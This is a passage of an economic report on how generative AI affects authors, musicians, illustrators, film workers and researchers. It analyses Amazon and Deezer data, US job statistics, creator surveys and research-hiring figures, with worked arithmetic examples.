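The first two rows explain why one study found AI in over half of 2025 releases while the other found substantial AI text in only 20% of its books. Fiction has less AI than travel or computing books, the 20% is an average that includes 2023, and excluding books with hardly any sales removes many AI books.

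The two studies also average differently. Reimers and Waldfogel averaged the logarithm of ratings, which describes a typical book, while Chakrabarty and colleagues averaged dollars, which best-sellers dominate. Suppose nine books sell 10 copies each and a tenth sells 1,000. If the best-seller's sales halve, average sales fall by 46%, from 109 to 59 copies, but the logarithmic average falls by only about 7%. Both results could be right if the loss fell mainly on the more successful human authors. Prices may also matter, since a book can keep its readers while earning less.

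Neither team measured what authors earn, which is roughly

$$\text{author's income} = \text{books per year} \times \text{revenue per book} \times \text{share the author keeps}$$

Reimers and Waldfogel found the first term stable for human-written books, and Chakrabarty and colleagues found the second falling in most genres. If the author's share has not changed, established authors in those genres are probably earning less from the books they write unaided. Some may be making up the difference by adding AI-assisted books. Suppose an author publishes two books a year, and each now earns $4,000 instead of $5,000. If she adds an AI-assisted book that earns $2,000, she again makes $10,000 a year, but from three books. Such additions would fit the rise in established authors' total output, but nobody has yet tested this explanation by following the same authors' incomes.

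Stable output is therefore weak evidence that authors are doing well, since people who enjoy the work may carry on when their pay falls.

### How a shared pool spreads the loss

AI books can cost an author money even if none of her readers leave. When a reader buys a novel for $4, the author's share does not depend on what anyone else buys. Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, works differently. Subscribers pay a monthly fee and borrow as many books as they like, and Amazon sets aside a fund each month and divides it among authors by the number of pages subscribers read:

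$$\text{payment to an author} = F \times \frac{r}{R}$$

Here F is the fund, r is the number of pages subscribers read in her books, and R is the number they read in all books. If the fund is $10 million and subscribers read 2 billion pages, each page earns half a cent, and an author with a million pages receives $5,000. Now suppose subscribers also read 500 million pages of AI books and the fund stays the same. Each page earns 0.4 cents and she receives $4,000, although subscribers read as many of her pages as before.

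In this case human authors together lose $2 million, spread evenly among them. If subscribers instead read 500 million fewer pages of human-written books to make time for the AI ones, the rate stays at half a cent. Human authors then lose $2.5 million, and the whole loss falls on those whose readers switched. In practice both would probably happen. Amazon can prevent the first kind of loss by enlarging the fund, which it might do if AI books brought in more subscribers.

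Chakrabarty and colleagues found a pattern that fits this explanation. In genres where more books were in Kindle Unlimited, books without AI text had a smaller lead over books with substantial AI text, by 8.5 percentage points in copies sold and 8.4 points in revenue. But they compared only a few genres, which differ in other ways, and they call the result an association. Their data do not separate borrowed books from bought ones, and they calculated revenue by multiplying copies by price, so they did not measure payments from the Kindle Unlimited fund. A subscription also makes it cheaper to try an unknown author, which may help AI books whatever happens to the payment per page.

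### AI music on Deezer

Music streaming depends on shared royalty pools even more than the book market does. Services pool the money for royalties and divide it according to use, according to the US law firm Venable (2026). A musician's payment follows the same formula, with streams in place of pages. The French service Deezer publishes unusually detailed figures on uploads of AI music and how much people listen to it, though it also sells software that detects AI music and has an interest in making such music look like a serious problem.

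Uploads have grown fast. WIPO reported that AI tracks made up 18% of uploads in April 2025, and the later figures come from Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*. Total uploads are the number of AI tracks divided by their share, and the last column is total uploads minus AI tracks.

| Date | Fully AI tracks per day | Share of uploads | Other tracks per day |
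|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | about 91,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | about 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | about 95,000 |

By October 2026, Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). Euronews' *Alarming study reveals that almost 40 per cent of music released globally* (2026) gives a similar share for July's releases worldwide, but it covers music that "used AI", which may include songs people made with AI's help. As with books, the AI tracks were added to a steady flow of other music. The last column includes some AI-assisted songs, because they are harder to detect.

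People hardly listen to AI-generated tracks. They account for 1 to 3% of streams on Deezer, and about 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% of streams overall, according to Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*. A fraudster uploads songs and has bots play them to collect royalties. Spreading a million plays across a thousand songs might avoid the attention that a million plays of one unknown song would attract, and AI makes it almost free to produce the thousand songs.

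Deezer doesn't pay royalties on streams it identifies as fraudulent. Out of every 1,000 streams, 10 to 30 are of AI tracks. If 85% of these are fraudulent, between 1.5 and 4.5 are genuine. About 80 of the 1,000 streams are fraudulent in total, including those of AI tracks, so AI tracks receive about 0.2 to 0.5% of the 920 streams that earn money. A musician who would otherwise earn $10,000 from Deezer loses at most about $50. If Deezer also paid for the fraudulent AI streams, she could lose around $300. Detecting fraud therefore protects her income more than persuading listeners to avoid AI music would.

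These losses are tiny next to the industry's forecast. Deezer cites a study for CISAC, an international group of societies that collect royalties for creators, which estimated that nearly 25% of creators' revenue, or up to €4 billion, would be at risk by 2028. The two figures may differ partly because musicians also earn money outside streaming. An advertiser or video producer who generates background music instead of commissioning it takes work from a composer, but this loss doesn't appear in Deezer's streaming data. The forecast also covers revenue "at risk", which could be much more than creators actually lose. Deezer and other companies with a stake in the result took part in the study.

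### Why music differs from books

AI books took about 20% of recent sales in a sample limited to self-published fiction released since 2023, while AI tracks take under 1% of paid listening on Deezer. Part of the difference arises because Deezer's figure covers all the music people play, including decades of old songs. But if a quarter of listening went to songs from the past two years, and all the AI listening fell within that quarter, the AI share of that newer music would still be under 4%.

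Amazon and Deezer also have different policies on AI works. Amazon requires authors to tell it when a book contains AI-generated text, but does not tell buyers. Deezer labels AI tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. In July 2026 it also began deleting AI tracks that fraudsters had used or that nobody had played for six months, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*. Deezer's figures probably understate how much AI music people would hear elsewhere, because the service does not recommend it.

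Some evidence suggests that AI music reaches people without their noticing. Deezer (2026) examined the libraries of more than 53,000 people who joined in October, mostly from other streaming services, and found that about 57% already had at least one fully AI track in their playlists. In a survey of streaming users in eight countries, 74% thought they had none. The 57% is not a share of listening, since one track in a playlist of hundreds adds few streams. In Deezer's 2025 survey, 97% of people who heard two AI songs and one human one failed to identify which were AI-made.

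Poor quality is therefore an unlikely explanation for the small audience. Adler's account of stardom fits better, because people want songs that they already know or that their friends listen to, and most AI tracks have no well-known artist behind them. A displaced worker's first song would have the same disadvantage. She would already struggle to stand out from the 95,000 or so non-AI tracks uploaded daily, and on a service that recommended AI tracks freely, she would also compete with tens of thousands of those a day.

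Payment rules can make it harder to start a music career. Since 2024, Spotify has paid recording royalties only on tracks with at least 1,000 streams in the previous year. The rule denies royalties to people who upload thousands of songs that get a few plays each, but also to a beginner whose song gets 900 genuine streams. At typical rates she loses only a few dollars, so the rule matters less to her than whether the service recommends her work.

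How much newcomers rely on AI can affect how many listeners they reach. Deezer does not recommend songs made entirely by AI, and a filter due before the end of 2026 will let users remove them from search results. In the latest survey, 41% of streaming users said they wanted to filter out fully AI-made music. The filter will not cover songs made with some AI assistance, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter as Survey Finds User Demand for Transparency* (2026). A former office worker who writes and sings her own song and uses AI to mix it can therefore still reach listeners who use the filter.

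## National job statistics and surveys of creative workers

Many authors and musicians also teach, perform or hold a second job, so book sales and song streams cannot show whether they still make a living. Government statisticians collect data on people's work and pay, and creators' organisations have surveyed their members about AI, but the results seem to conflict. A study of American artists found no clear fall in their earnings, yet the country's film, broadcasting and publishing companies have shed many jobs since 2022, and almost half the illustrators in a British survey had lost work to AI.

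### Artists' earnings and hours

Christos Makridis's *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (2025), published in the Journal of Cultural Economics in 2026, uses data from 2017 to 2024 to compare American artistic occupations that AI could affect a lot with those it could affect little, ranked by their exposure to large language models. In *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, an article for the polling company Gallup, Makridis gives exposure scores of about 0.70 for composers and music directors, 0.54 for special effects artists and animators, 0.18 for actors and 0.04 for dancers. If AI were pushing down artists' pay, composers' earnings should have fallen behind dancers' after 2022.

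National statistics do not clearly show that earnings or employment fell in the occupations more exposed to AI. In data that employers report to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the estimated effect on pay was slightly positive but too small to distinguish from zero. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which includes freelancers, earnings in the more exposed occupations rose modestly in 2023, and part of the rise faded in 2024. Employment results were mixed, with some versions of the analysis showing weaker growth in the exposed occupations in 2023. Makridis told his university's W. P. Carey School of Business that the margins of error were large (*Post-ChatGPT*), so he could have missed a moderate fall in earnings.

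The clearest change was in working hours. Artists in the exposed occupations began working longer hours in 2022 and still were in 2024. If an artist works 4% longer and earns 1% more, her hourly pay falls by about 3%.

Makridis suggests that AI has changed how artists work, and they may be spending more time experimenting. Others may have taken extra work to replace lost commissions. The Census Bureau classes people by their main job but asks about their earnings and hours in all jobs, so an illustrator who loses $8,000 of commissions and earns it back by teaching at a lower hourly rate would appear in the data as an illustrator with steady earnings and longer hours. Neither explanation fully fits the timing, because hours were already rising in 2022 and ChatGPT was not released until November 30 of that year. Some of the increase in hours was probably recovery from the pandemic.

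The pandemic also makes the comparison between occupations less reliable. Dancers and actors lost much of their work when theatres closed in 2020 and regained it as theatres reopened. Their recovery could make employment in the exposed occupations look weak by comparison in 2023 even if AI had no effect. The Hollywood actors' strike that year would have skewed the comparison the other way by lowering earnings in a less exposed occupation.

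The exposure rating may misplace some visual artists too, because it covers language models, while illustrators compete most directly with image generators. If it rates illustrators too low, any fall in their pay would lower pay in the less exposed group, narrowing the gap between the groups and hiding the damage. The method would also miss any harm that spread evenly across all the arts.

As with the Upwork data, average earnings leave out people who have left. Makridis's result is therefore compatible with a shrinking profession whose remaining members earn fairly well.

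### Jobs in film, publishing and broadcasting

Joseph Politano, who writes an economics newsletter, found in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (2026) that American creative industries had lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, about 50,000 of them in the latest year. Only the recessions of 2001 and 2008 had brought losses of similar size and length. Nearly half of the lost jobs were in film, television and sound recording, and more than 70,000 were in written publishing.

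Politano blames AI for only part of the job losses. He also lists mergers in Hollywood, production moving abroad, and audiences leaving traditional media for creators on social media. Newspapers and magazines had been cutting jobs for decades. He notes that media companies have reasons to keep quiet about using AI, since it could anger the public and weaken their copyrights. He thinks the clearest sign of AI's influence may be that every digital branch of the arts has lost jobs while in-person entertainment has kept growing.

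The official figures support part of this account. The table comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), which covers employees on company payrolls. The changes are calculated from its seasonally adjusted figures.

| US industry | Jobs, October 2025 | Jobs, October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film and sound recording | 348,000 | 328,400 | down 5.6% |
| Broadcasting and content providers | 342,800 | 327,600 | down 4.4% |
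| Publishing, including software | 903,500 | 880,000 | down 2.6% |
| Advertising and public relations | 481,100 | 478,200 | down 0.6% |
| Specialised design services | 147,300 | 151,300 | up 2.7% |
| Performing arts and spectator sports | 605,000 | 592,900 | down 2.0% |
| Museums and historical sites | 181,000 | 184,400 | up 1.9% |
| All industries outside farming | 158,408,000 | 159,293,000 | up 0.6% |

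The first three industries lost a combined 58,300 jobs, close to Politano's estimate of about 50,000 a year. But the official publishing category includes software companies, so not all of its losses were among people who write, edit or design publications. Design firms added 4,000 jobs, although Politano counts graphic design among the businesses in an unusual downturn. The official design category also covers interior and industrial designers, who may have done better than graphic designers.

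These counts can change a lot after publication. In December 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries* put film and sound jobs for that October at 390,000. The Bureau has since lowered that figure by 42,000 to 348,000, a revision twice as large as the industry's job losses over the following year. It corrects its estimates each year against unemployment insurance tax records, so the 2026 figures may change too. The October figures in the table were preliminary. The next month's report lowered total job growth for September and October by 78,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Film and music jobs rose in November, according to Inquisitr's *U.S. employers shed 6,000 jobs even as unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026).

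### When the film jobs disappeared

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026) gives monthly figures for film and video production. These allow a rough test of Politano's explanations, because the strikes, the streaming boom and the arrival of AI happened at different times.

| Month | Production jobs | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 244,800 | Just before the pandemic |
| October 2022 | 289,100 | Peak |
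| January 2023 | 233,400 | Two months after ChatGPT's launch |
| April 2023 | 251,800 | Just before the writers' strike |
| October 2023 | 204,100 | During the actors' strike |
| February 2024 | 232,800 | After both strikes |
| December 2024 | 200,600 | |
| February 2026 | 185,200 | Preliminary figure |

Between October 2022 and January 2023 the industry lost 55,700 jobs, more than half of its total loss since the peak. The strikes had not yet begun, and no studio could have replaced film crews with AI that winter. The industry regained some of those jobs by April, lost more during the strikes and regained some afterwards.

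AI is a more plausible cause of the next decline, when the industry lost 47,600 jobs between February 2024 and February 2026. But two thirds of that loss came in the first ten months, before AI video tools had improved much, and mergers and foreign production could also explain it. California had 131,900 film and sound jobs in 2023 and 131,500 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees* series for the state, so employment there did not recover after the strikes either.

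The size of the decline also depends on the starting date. Politano's four years begin close to the peak. By February 2026, production jobs were 36% below their October 2022 level, but 24% below their February 2020 level. The 36% decline includes the end of a boom in which studios had added more than 44,000 jobs above the pre-pandemic level.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries* gives figures that look more like the effect of automation. The industry's output rose 3.7% in 2023 and fell 1.4% in 2024, while the labour it used fell 14.8% and then 6.5%. Over the two years, it produced about 2% more with a fifth less labour. However, the strikes stopped new shooting while studios could still sell finished films and old series, which would raise output per hour without any new technology.

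Not everyone who still has a film job works full time. In August 2026 the average job in film and sound paid $42.97 an hour for 26 hours a week, or about $1,117 a week. The average private-sector job paid less per hour but more per week, about $1,299. Some film workers hold several jobs, and employers' reports count each job separately, so a person's weekly income may be higher than $1,117.

Unemployment among film and sound workers rose from 7.9% in July to 19.3% in October. The increase is too steep to take literally, because the survey covers about 60,000 households and can include at most a few hundred film workers. Industry payrolls also grew slightly that October. But even the July rate was well above the national 4.1%, and a former office worker looking for a film job now has to compete with experienced crew members who are also looking.

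#### Self-employed workers

Employers report only the people on their payrolls, so the monthly job counts leave out freelancers. Suppose an advertising agency employs ten designers and buys pictures from twenty freelance illustrators. If it starts making half of those pictures with AI, the freelancers lose half of that income while the agency still reports ten jobs. This may be one reason design firms were hiring while illustrators reported losing commissions.

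Payroll counts can also overstate job losses. If a studio dismisses an editor and then hires her as a contractor, the count falls by one although she is still editing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Information* includes self-employed people who have not set up a company. On that measure, film and video employment fell by 16% between 2022 and 2025, while average payroll jobs in film production and cinemas fell by about 21%. The two measures do not cover exactly the same businesses, but they suggest that some film workers became self-employed and that most of the decline was real.

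The government's monthly household survey also covers the self-employed, but it is too small to detect modest changes in creative work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics considers a monthly change in total US employment statistically significant only if it reaches about 650,000 in the household survey, compared with about 122,000 in employers' reports. Only about three million people work in arts and media occupations, so the household survey could miss large losses among them.

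*The Art in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Canadian report by Viet Vu and Mahtab Laghaei, describes another loss that job counts measure poorly. They expect much of the harm to creative workers to come from people in other occupations who now make their own pictures and text. If an office manager generates a newsletter image instead of hiring a freelance illustrator, her occupation doesn't change in the statistics, and no employer reports the illustrator's lost work.

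Vu and Laghaei rate occupations by how much contact their workers will have with AI and by how likely AI is to help rather than replace them. About 36% of Canada's 690,000 creative-sector workers are in jobs with high contact and a low chance of being helped, compared with 29% of all workers. They think AI will spread fastest in creative tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as simple editing and graphics. For example, a manager may accept a slightly wrong picture in a newsletter to save money. This is also the sort of work that beginners and freelancers get.

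### In-person entertainment

In-person entertainment is the best candidate for creative work that AI cannot take over, but the growth Politano reported had stopped by 2026. Performing arts and spectator sports lost 12,100 jobs in the year to October. Amusement parks, casinos, gyms and similar businesses lost 29,000, while museums gained 3,400. Politano's data covered several years, and some of the earlier growth must have been recovery from the pandemic, when theatres and concert halls closed.

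Most jobs in arts, entertainment and recreation are not creative. Of the 2.66 million people who worked in the sector in October 2026, about 1.88 million worked in amusement, gambling and recreation. Another 592,900 worked in performing arts and spectator sports, which also includes sports teams and ticket sellers. Performing arts and spectator sports would have to grow to 3.7 times its size to take in 1% of American workers, or 1.6 million people.

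An in-person audience does not guarantee job growth. Cinemas had 117,600 employees in October 2022 and 116,900 in February 2026, still well below the 144,400 of February 2020. Ticket sales also depend on what studios make, so a decline in production can eventually hurt cinema workers.

Politano's history of the music business is more encouraging. Music companies earn less from streaming than they did from CDs in the 1990s, even before adjusting for inflation, but concerts and merchandise have provided a growing share of musicians' income. Musicians who could play live therefore had another way to earn money when recordings became cheap. Illustrators and copywriters have no obvious equivalent to live performance, and displaced workers who turned to music would need to perform well enough to sell tickets.

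### Surveys of creative workers

Creators' organisations have used surveys to try to count the losses that official statistics miss. Miller Corrêa de Brito's *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* (2026) reports a survey by Britain's Association of Illustrators, and PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* covers a January 2026 survey by Britain's Association of Photographers. The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* describes a survey by Japan's Freelance League, and The Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact* (2026) describes one by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei and the Freelance Association. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew's *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) reports a survey of artists in several countries, most of them in the United States.

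| Survey | Respondents | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Association of Illustrators, 2026 | 549 | 46% had lost work to AI, and over half had lower income than a year earlier |
| Association of Photographers, January 2026 | About 600 | 58% had lost work to AI, but income rose 10% |
| Freelance League of Japan, October 2025 | 24,991 | About 12% had lost income because of AI |
| Nikkei and Freelance Association, spring 2026 | About 300 | AI had lowered income for 22% and raised it for 9% |
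| Jiang and colleagues, October 2025 to January 2026 | 378 | 54% said AI had reduced their income, and 61% said it had disrupted their work |

The British figures for lost work are much higher than the Japanese ones for lost income, and the wording of the questions explains part of the gap. An illustrator has lost work to AI if one client, once, used AI instead of hiring her. Suppose she could expect 20 commissions a year and each has a 3% chance of going to AI. The chance that she loses at least one is

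$$1 - 0.97^{20} \approx 0.46$$

On these assumptions, 46% of illustrators would lose work in a year even though AI took only 3% of commissions. AI's real share of commissions could be much larger, since the 46% could include people who lost most of their clients.

In the Japanese survey, about 9.3% of respondents had lost between 10% and 50% of their income, and 2.7% had lost more than half. If the first group lost 30% on average and the second lost 75%, and everyone had earned about the same before, AI reduced respondents' combined income by about 5%. That is roughly the fall that Hui and colleagues found in writers' platform earnings, although the workers, countries and years differ. Amber V reports in *89% of Japanese artists consider generative AI "a serious threat" to their livelihood* that far more respondents, 93.3%, worried about losing current or future work.

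#### Who chooses to answer

None of these surveys drew a random sample of creative workers. People who have lost work to AI have more reason to answer a questionnaire about it, so the results probably overstate the share who have been hurt. If people who have lost work are k times as likely to respond as others, and s is the share of respondents who report a loss, the true share p is

$$p = \frac{s}{s + k(1-s)}$$

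If illustrators who had lost work were twice as likely to respond to the survey as those who hadn't, the 46% reported would correspond to a true share of 30%. If they were three times as likely, the true share would be 22%. Nobody knows the actual ratio, and illustrators who had lost work could even have been less likely to respond, because those who lost so much that they left illustration may no longer receive the association's emails.

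The photographers' survey leaves wide uncertainty because about 600 of the association's 3,000 members answered. Of those, 58%, or about 350, had lost work. The share for the whole association could be anywhere from 12%, if none of the other 2,400 members had lost work, to 92%, if all of them had. A larger survey does not solve this problem. The Japanese survey had almost 25,000 respondents, which would give a margin of error under half a percentage point if they were a random sample, but they volunteered.

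The way organisers present a survey can also affect the answers. The Association of Illustrators' *AI and the Future of Illustration* opened by telling respondents that some illustrators were already seeing lower fees, shorter deadlines and unauthorised use of their work, and said their answers would help inform decision-makers. Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* describes an earlier joint report in which the association and four other British creators' groups called for government action on AI. The organisers' interest gives worried members an extra reason to respond, though it does not make the answers false.

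Jiang and colleagues checked the portfolios of most of their participants, so impostors are unlikely to have distorted their results. But they recruited mainly through social media and artists' networks, and told people the study was about AI's effects on work. They acknowledge this may have attracted people with strong negative views. Among respondents, 99% disliked generative AI and 85% never used it at work.

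Other surveys covered very different groups. About one in four artists in Gallup's panel used AI frequently, while Vu and Laghaei cite an Adobe survey in which 86% of young digital content creators had adopted it. Adobe, which sells AI image tools, also surveyed 1,433 creative professionals and creators for a 2026 report. *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* reported that AI was redistributing work rather than replacing it, and that job advertisements for creative professionals had risen over six months. Six months is too short to separate a trend from seasonal changes, and job advertisements don't include most freelance commissions.

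The rise in the illustrators' figure may be more informative than its level. Corrêa de Brito reports an increase of 14% since 2025, which probably means 14 percentage points, from 32% to 46%. If affected illustrators were twice as likely as others to respond in each year, the true share rose from 19% to 30%. The rise would be misleading if the association promoted its survey differently in 2026, or if anger about AI had made affected members more willing to respond. Part of the rise would also happen automatically, because anyone who has ever lost a commission to AI stays in the affected group.

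#### Commissions that never arrive

Survey respondents also have to guess what they would have earned without AI. A client who generates a picture instead of commissioning one does not usually tell the illustrator. Suppose an illustrator normally gets 20 commissions a year and this year gets 15, and one client tells her that he used AI. She could report losing a twentieth of her work to AI if she counts only that client, or a quarter if she blames AI for all five missing commissions. The other four clients may have cut their budgets or chosen another illustrator, perhaps one who used AI and charged less.

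A freelancer could underestimate how much work she has lost to AI. If her commissions fell from 20 to 15 but would have risen to 25 in a growing economy without AI, she would notice a loss of five when the real loss was ten. In the Nikkei survey, 40% attributed lower income to clients replacing orders with AI, the most common explanation, and 24% blamed competitors who used it. These answers are workers' opinions about why clients ordered less, which only the clients know.

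Totals based on such guesses can be unreliable, as the photographers' losses show. Respondents lost an average of £34,900 a year, according to PetaPixel. PhotoWorkout's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI* puts the total at £104.7 million, which is £34,900 multiplied by all 3,000 members, even though the membership includes students and agents and 42% of respondents did not report losing any work.

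PetaPixel gives the total loss as "£1,012 million ($1.4M)". The dollar amount suggests that it should be £1.012 million, which would be the losses of only 29 photographers at £34,900 each. Perhaps only 29 respondents could estimate their loss. If so, their average is weak evidence about the other 570 or so.

According to PhotoWorkout, the average loss reported by photographers has risen 142% since 2025, which would put the previous average at about £14,400. The share of photographers who had lost work stayed at 58%. The Association of Photographers' *Brave New World?* (2026) describes the 142% as a fall in income, but income can't fall by more than 100% unless it becomes negative.

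The 10% rise in respondents' income does not disprove the losses. If a photographer loses a £500 product shoot to AI and gains £5,000 of wedding work, her income rises even though she lost work to AI. The average can also rise if struggling photographers leave the profession or stop answering the survey. The number of commissioned images that members licensed fell by 65%, so if licensing had been their only source of income, they would have had to earn more than three times as much per image as before. More likely, members earned more from other work, or different people answered in the two years.

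#### Changes in the work itself

Some creators still have work, but the work has changed. More than 60% of the British illustrators had received a brief or reference pictures made with AI, and 36% had been hired to copy an AI-made image. Official counts would still include these illustrators as employed. A client who already has the picture may want to pay only for the drawing, since AI has done the part that used to require the illustrator's ideas.

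Among Jiang and colleagues' respondents, about a third faced shorter deadlines and 65% saw no change. In the Nikkei survey, 24% of creators had clients who wanted proof that no AI was involved. An illustrator who records herself drawing as proof spends extra time on each commission. Such demands could help explain why hours rose without a matching rise in earnings, though Makridis's data end in 2024, before most of these surveys.

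A few artists have benefited from AI. One illustrator told Jiang and colleagues that AI-made pictures had brought her more customers because people cared about handmade things. In the Nikkei survey, income had risen for 9% of respondents and fallen for more than twice as many. Jiang and colleagues' respondents were gloomier, and 77% of them thought AI had harmed their career growth, while 1% thought it had helped.

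### Reconciling the figures

Makridis and Politano mostly measured different things. Makridis compared pay among artists until 2024, and Politano counted jobs in industries until 2026. Makridis's data counts a designer at a bank as an artist, though the designer doesn't work in a creative industry, and leaves out a cinema cashier, who is part of the film industry. If studios dismiss 1,000 people and keep paying the others as before, Politano's count falls, but the average earnings in Makridis's study barely change.

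The decline in American film jobs is real, since it also appears in the count that includes self-employed people. AI probably explains only part of it, and perhaps a small part, because many of the jobs disappeared before AI could have been the cause. Losses among freelance illustrators are probably real too, as they fit what researchers found on Upwork, Pixiv and the stock-image site, where the results did not depend on volunteers' opinions. It is not known whether AI has taken 3% of commissions or 30%.

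Tax records would give a better answer than either job counts or surveys. Researchers could start with everyone who reported income from illustration, music or writing in 2021 and track their total income each year, including from other jobs. They would see who left creative work and whether they earned more or less afterwards. To help separate AI's effect from a general slump, researchers could compare people who had sold mostly stock pictures and advertising copy with people who had sold portraits and live performances. Separate records of self-employment income and wages would also show whether artists were replacing commissions with other work.

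Researchers could get the missing evidence from clients by asking a random sample of businesses what they spent on freelance pictures and text each year and how many pictures and texts they made with AI. For film, they could compare American job losses with employment in Britain, Canada and other countries that attract American productions. If jobs grew there while falling in Hollywood, the likely cause would be production moving abroad. If jobs fell everywhere, AI or weaker demand would be more likely.

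## Evidence from research and journalism

Office workers who take the advice to move into intellectual work would mostly look for jobs in research or journalism. Governments, universities and companies pay researchers, and the public can often read the results for free. News publishers, by contrast, earn their money from advertising and subscriptions, so they depend on an audience much as authors and musicians do.

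### Who pays for research posts

Researchers rarely run out of questions, but the number of papers they could write has little bearing on how many of them find jobs. A research department can employ roughly

$$\text{posts} = \frac{B - E}{c}$$

people, where B is its yearly budget, E is what it spends on equipment, materials and computing, and c is the cost of employing one researcher. With a budget of $10 million, $2 million of other spending and a cost of $160,000 per person, it has 50 posts. If AI helps those 50 people write twice as many papers, the department still has 50 posts. If it spends another $1 million on AI, it can afford only 43 unless somebody raises its budget.

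American universities train far more researchers than they hire. They awarded 58,131 research doctorates in 2024, according to NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*, the US government's annual census of new PhDs. The table shows where those graduates were going. The last row includes people who were leaving the country, had no job yet or did not answer.

| Position in the United States | Graduates, 2024 | Share of all doctorates |
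|---|---|---|
| Academic job other than a postdoc | 8,098 | 14% |
| Postdoc (a temporary research post) | 13,296 | 23% |
| Industry or business | 8,266 | 14% |
| Government, nonprofit or other | 4,105 | 7% |
| None reported | 24,366 | 42% |

The 14% in academic jobs doesn't measure a graduate's chance of a permanent post, because some of those jobs are temporary and some postdocs will find permanent ones later. Anft (2025), in *The Shifting State of Faculty Hiring*, says 10 to 20% of PhDs eventually get permanent academic posts, but his source is an advice website.

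Among new PhDs who took a job other than a postdoc, the share going into academia fell from 56% in 2004 to 40% in 2024. Academic jobs have also become less secure. In 2023, about 32% of US faculty had full-time posts with tenure (a permanent contract) or a path to it, down from 53% in 1987, according to the American Association of University Professors' *Data Snapshot*.

Even in computing, which ought to be the best case because AI has made it so valuable, the number of professors fell at every tenure-track rank in 2025. This was the first such fall in at least five years, according to *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, a survey by the Computing Research Association (CRA). The number of assistant professors, the most junior rank, fell 6.6% but was still 20% higher than in 2020. New computer science doctorates rose 16% in 2025 to a record, CRA reports. About 11% of computing PhDs in a survey for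 2022–23 had gone straight into tenure-track posts, according to Undark (2025).

Computing departments also left 85 of their 388 openings for assistant professors unfilled, most often because candidates had turned down the offer. Departments were competing for the same people, so these vacancies don't necessarily mean there was room for newcomers. About a third of the assistant professors they did hire came from other universities, which left vacancies there. Departments still expected to employ 11.5% more assistant professors within a year.

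Academic hiring varies in other fields. *Job market update, fall 2026* (Deal, 2026) reports that advertisements for professor-track jobs in linguistics had their third-worst start to an academic year on record, slightly better than the year before. That decline has lasted ten years, so it began long before ChatGPT. Political science did better. APSA's *Students on the Job Market* found that a little over a third of candidates took tenure-track posts in 2024–25, but the survey covered only 181 people. AI has also created some academic jobs. *Universities Are on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree* (Palmer, 2026) describes strong demand for philosophers who specialise in AI, but only a handful of people have that background.

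#### Tighter budgets and fewer training places

American public funding is moving in the wrong direction for people hoping to enter research. Bankston and Ginther (2026) write in an opinion article, *An Uncertain Landscape for Science Funding*, that the National Science Foundation withheld $1.4 billion of its research budget in the 2026 fiscal year. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, spent its whole budget but made fewer grants, because it paid for more of them several years in advance. An agency with $10 million for new projects that cost $500,000 a year each can start 20 if it pays one year at a time, but only five if it pays four years up front. The early payments free up money later, but for now fewer laboratories can hire. The NIH did fund a record number of early-career researchers seeking their first grant.

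Companies have not made up the difference. Among new PhDs taking jobs, the share going into industry more than doubled between 2004 and 2024, but it has fallen in every science and engineering field since at least 2022, according to NCSES.

Universities are also admitting fewer doctoral students. AAU, an association of leading research universities, reports that doctoral admissions at 55 of its members fell by 15% in autumn 2026, even though applications from within the United States rose by 3%. At the 2024 rate, American universities would need about 27 years to award 1.6 million doctorates, one for every hundred American workers. Many research jobs do not require a doctorate, but the better-paid ones often do.

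### How many more papers AI users write

Scientists who use AI seem to publish more, although researchers disagree about how much more. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) from three large repositories, up to June 2024. They used a program to flag abstracts whose wording resembled a language model's, and treated each author's first flagged paper as the point when that author adopted AI.

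Adopters went on to post more papers than similar authors who had no flagged papers: 36% more in the repository for physics, mathematics and computer science, 53% more in the one for biology, and 60% more in the one for social science and law. The increase was largest, at up to 89%, for authors with Asian names working in Asia, who probably save the most time on writing in English.

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that the method could produce such a rise even if AI had no effect. Suppose an author averages one paper a month, and the program flags 30% of all papers at random. The month before her first flagged paper cannot contain a flagged paper, so it averages only 0.7 papers. Later months average one again, and her output appears to jump by 43%. If p is the share of papers the program flags and papers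 arrive at random, the false rise is

$$\frac{1}{1-p} - 1$$

They then repeated the analysis with flags that had nothing to do with AI. When they flagged every abstract that contained the word "data", "paper" or "find", output appeared to rise by about 45%, slightly more than with their copy of the AI detector. Random flags produced an apparent rise of about 35%. The real detector produced one of about 12% on papers from before ChatGPT existed.

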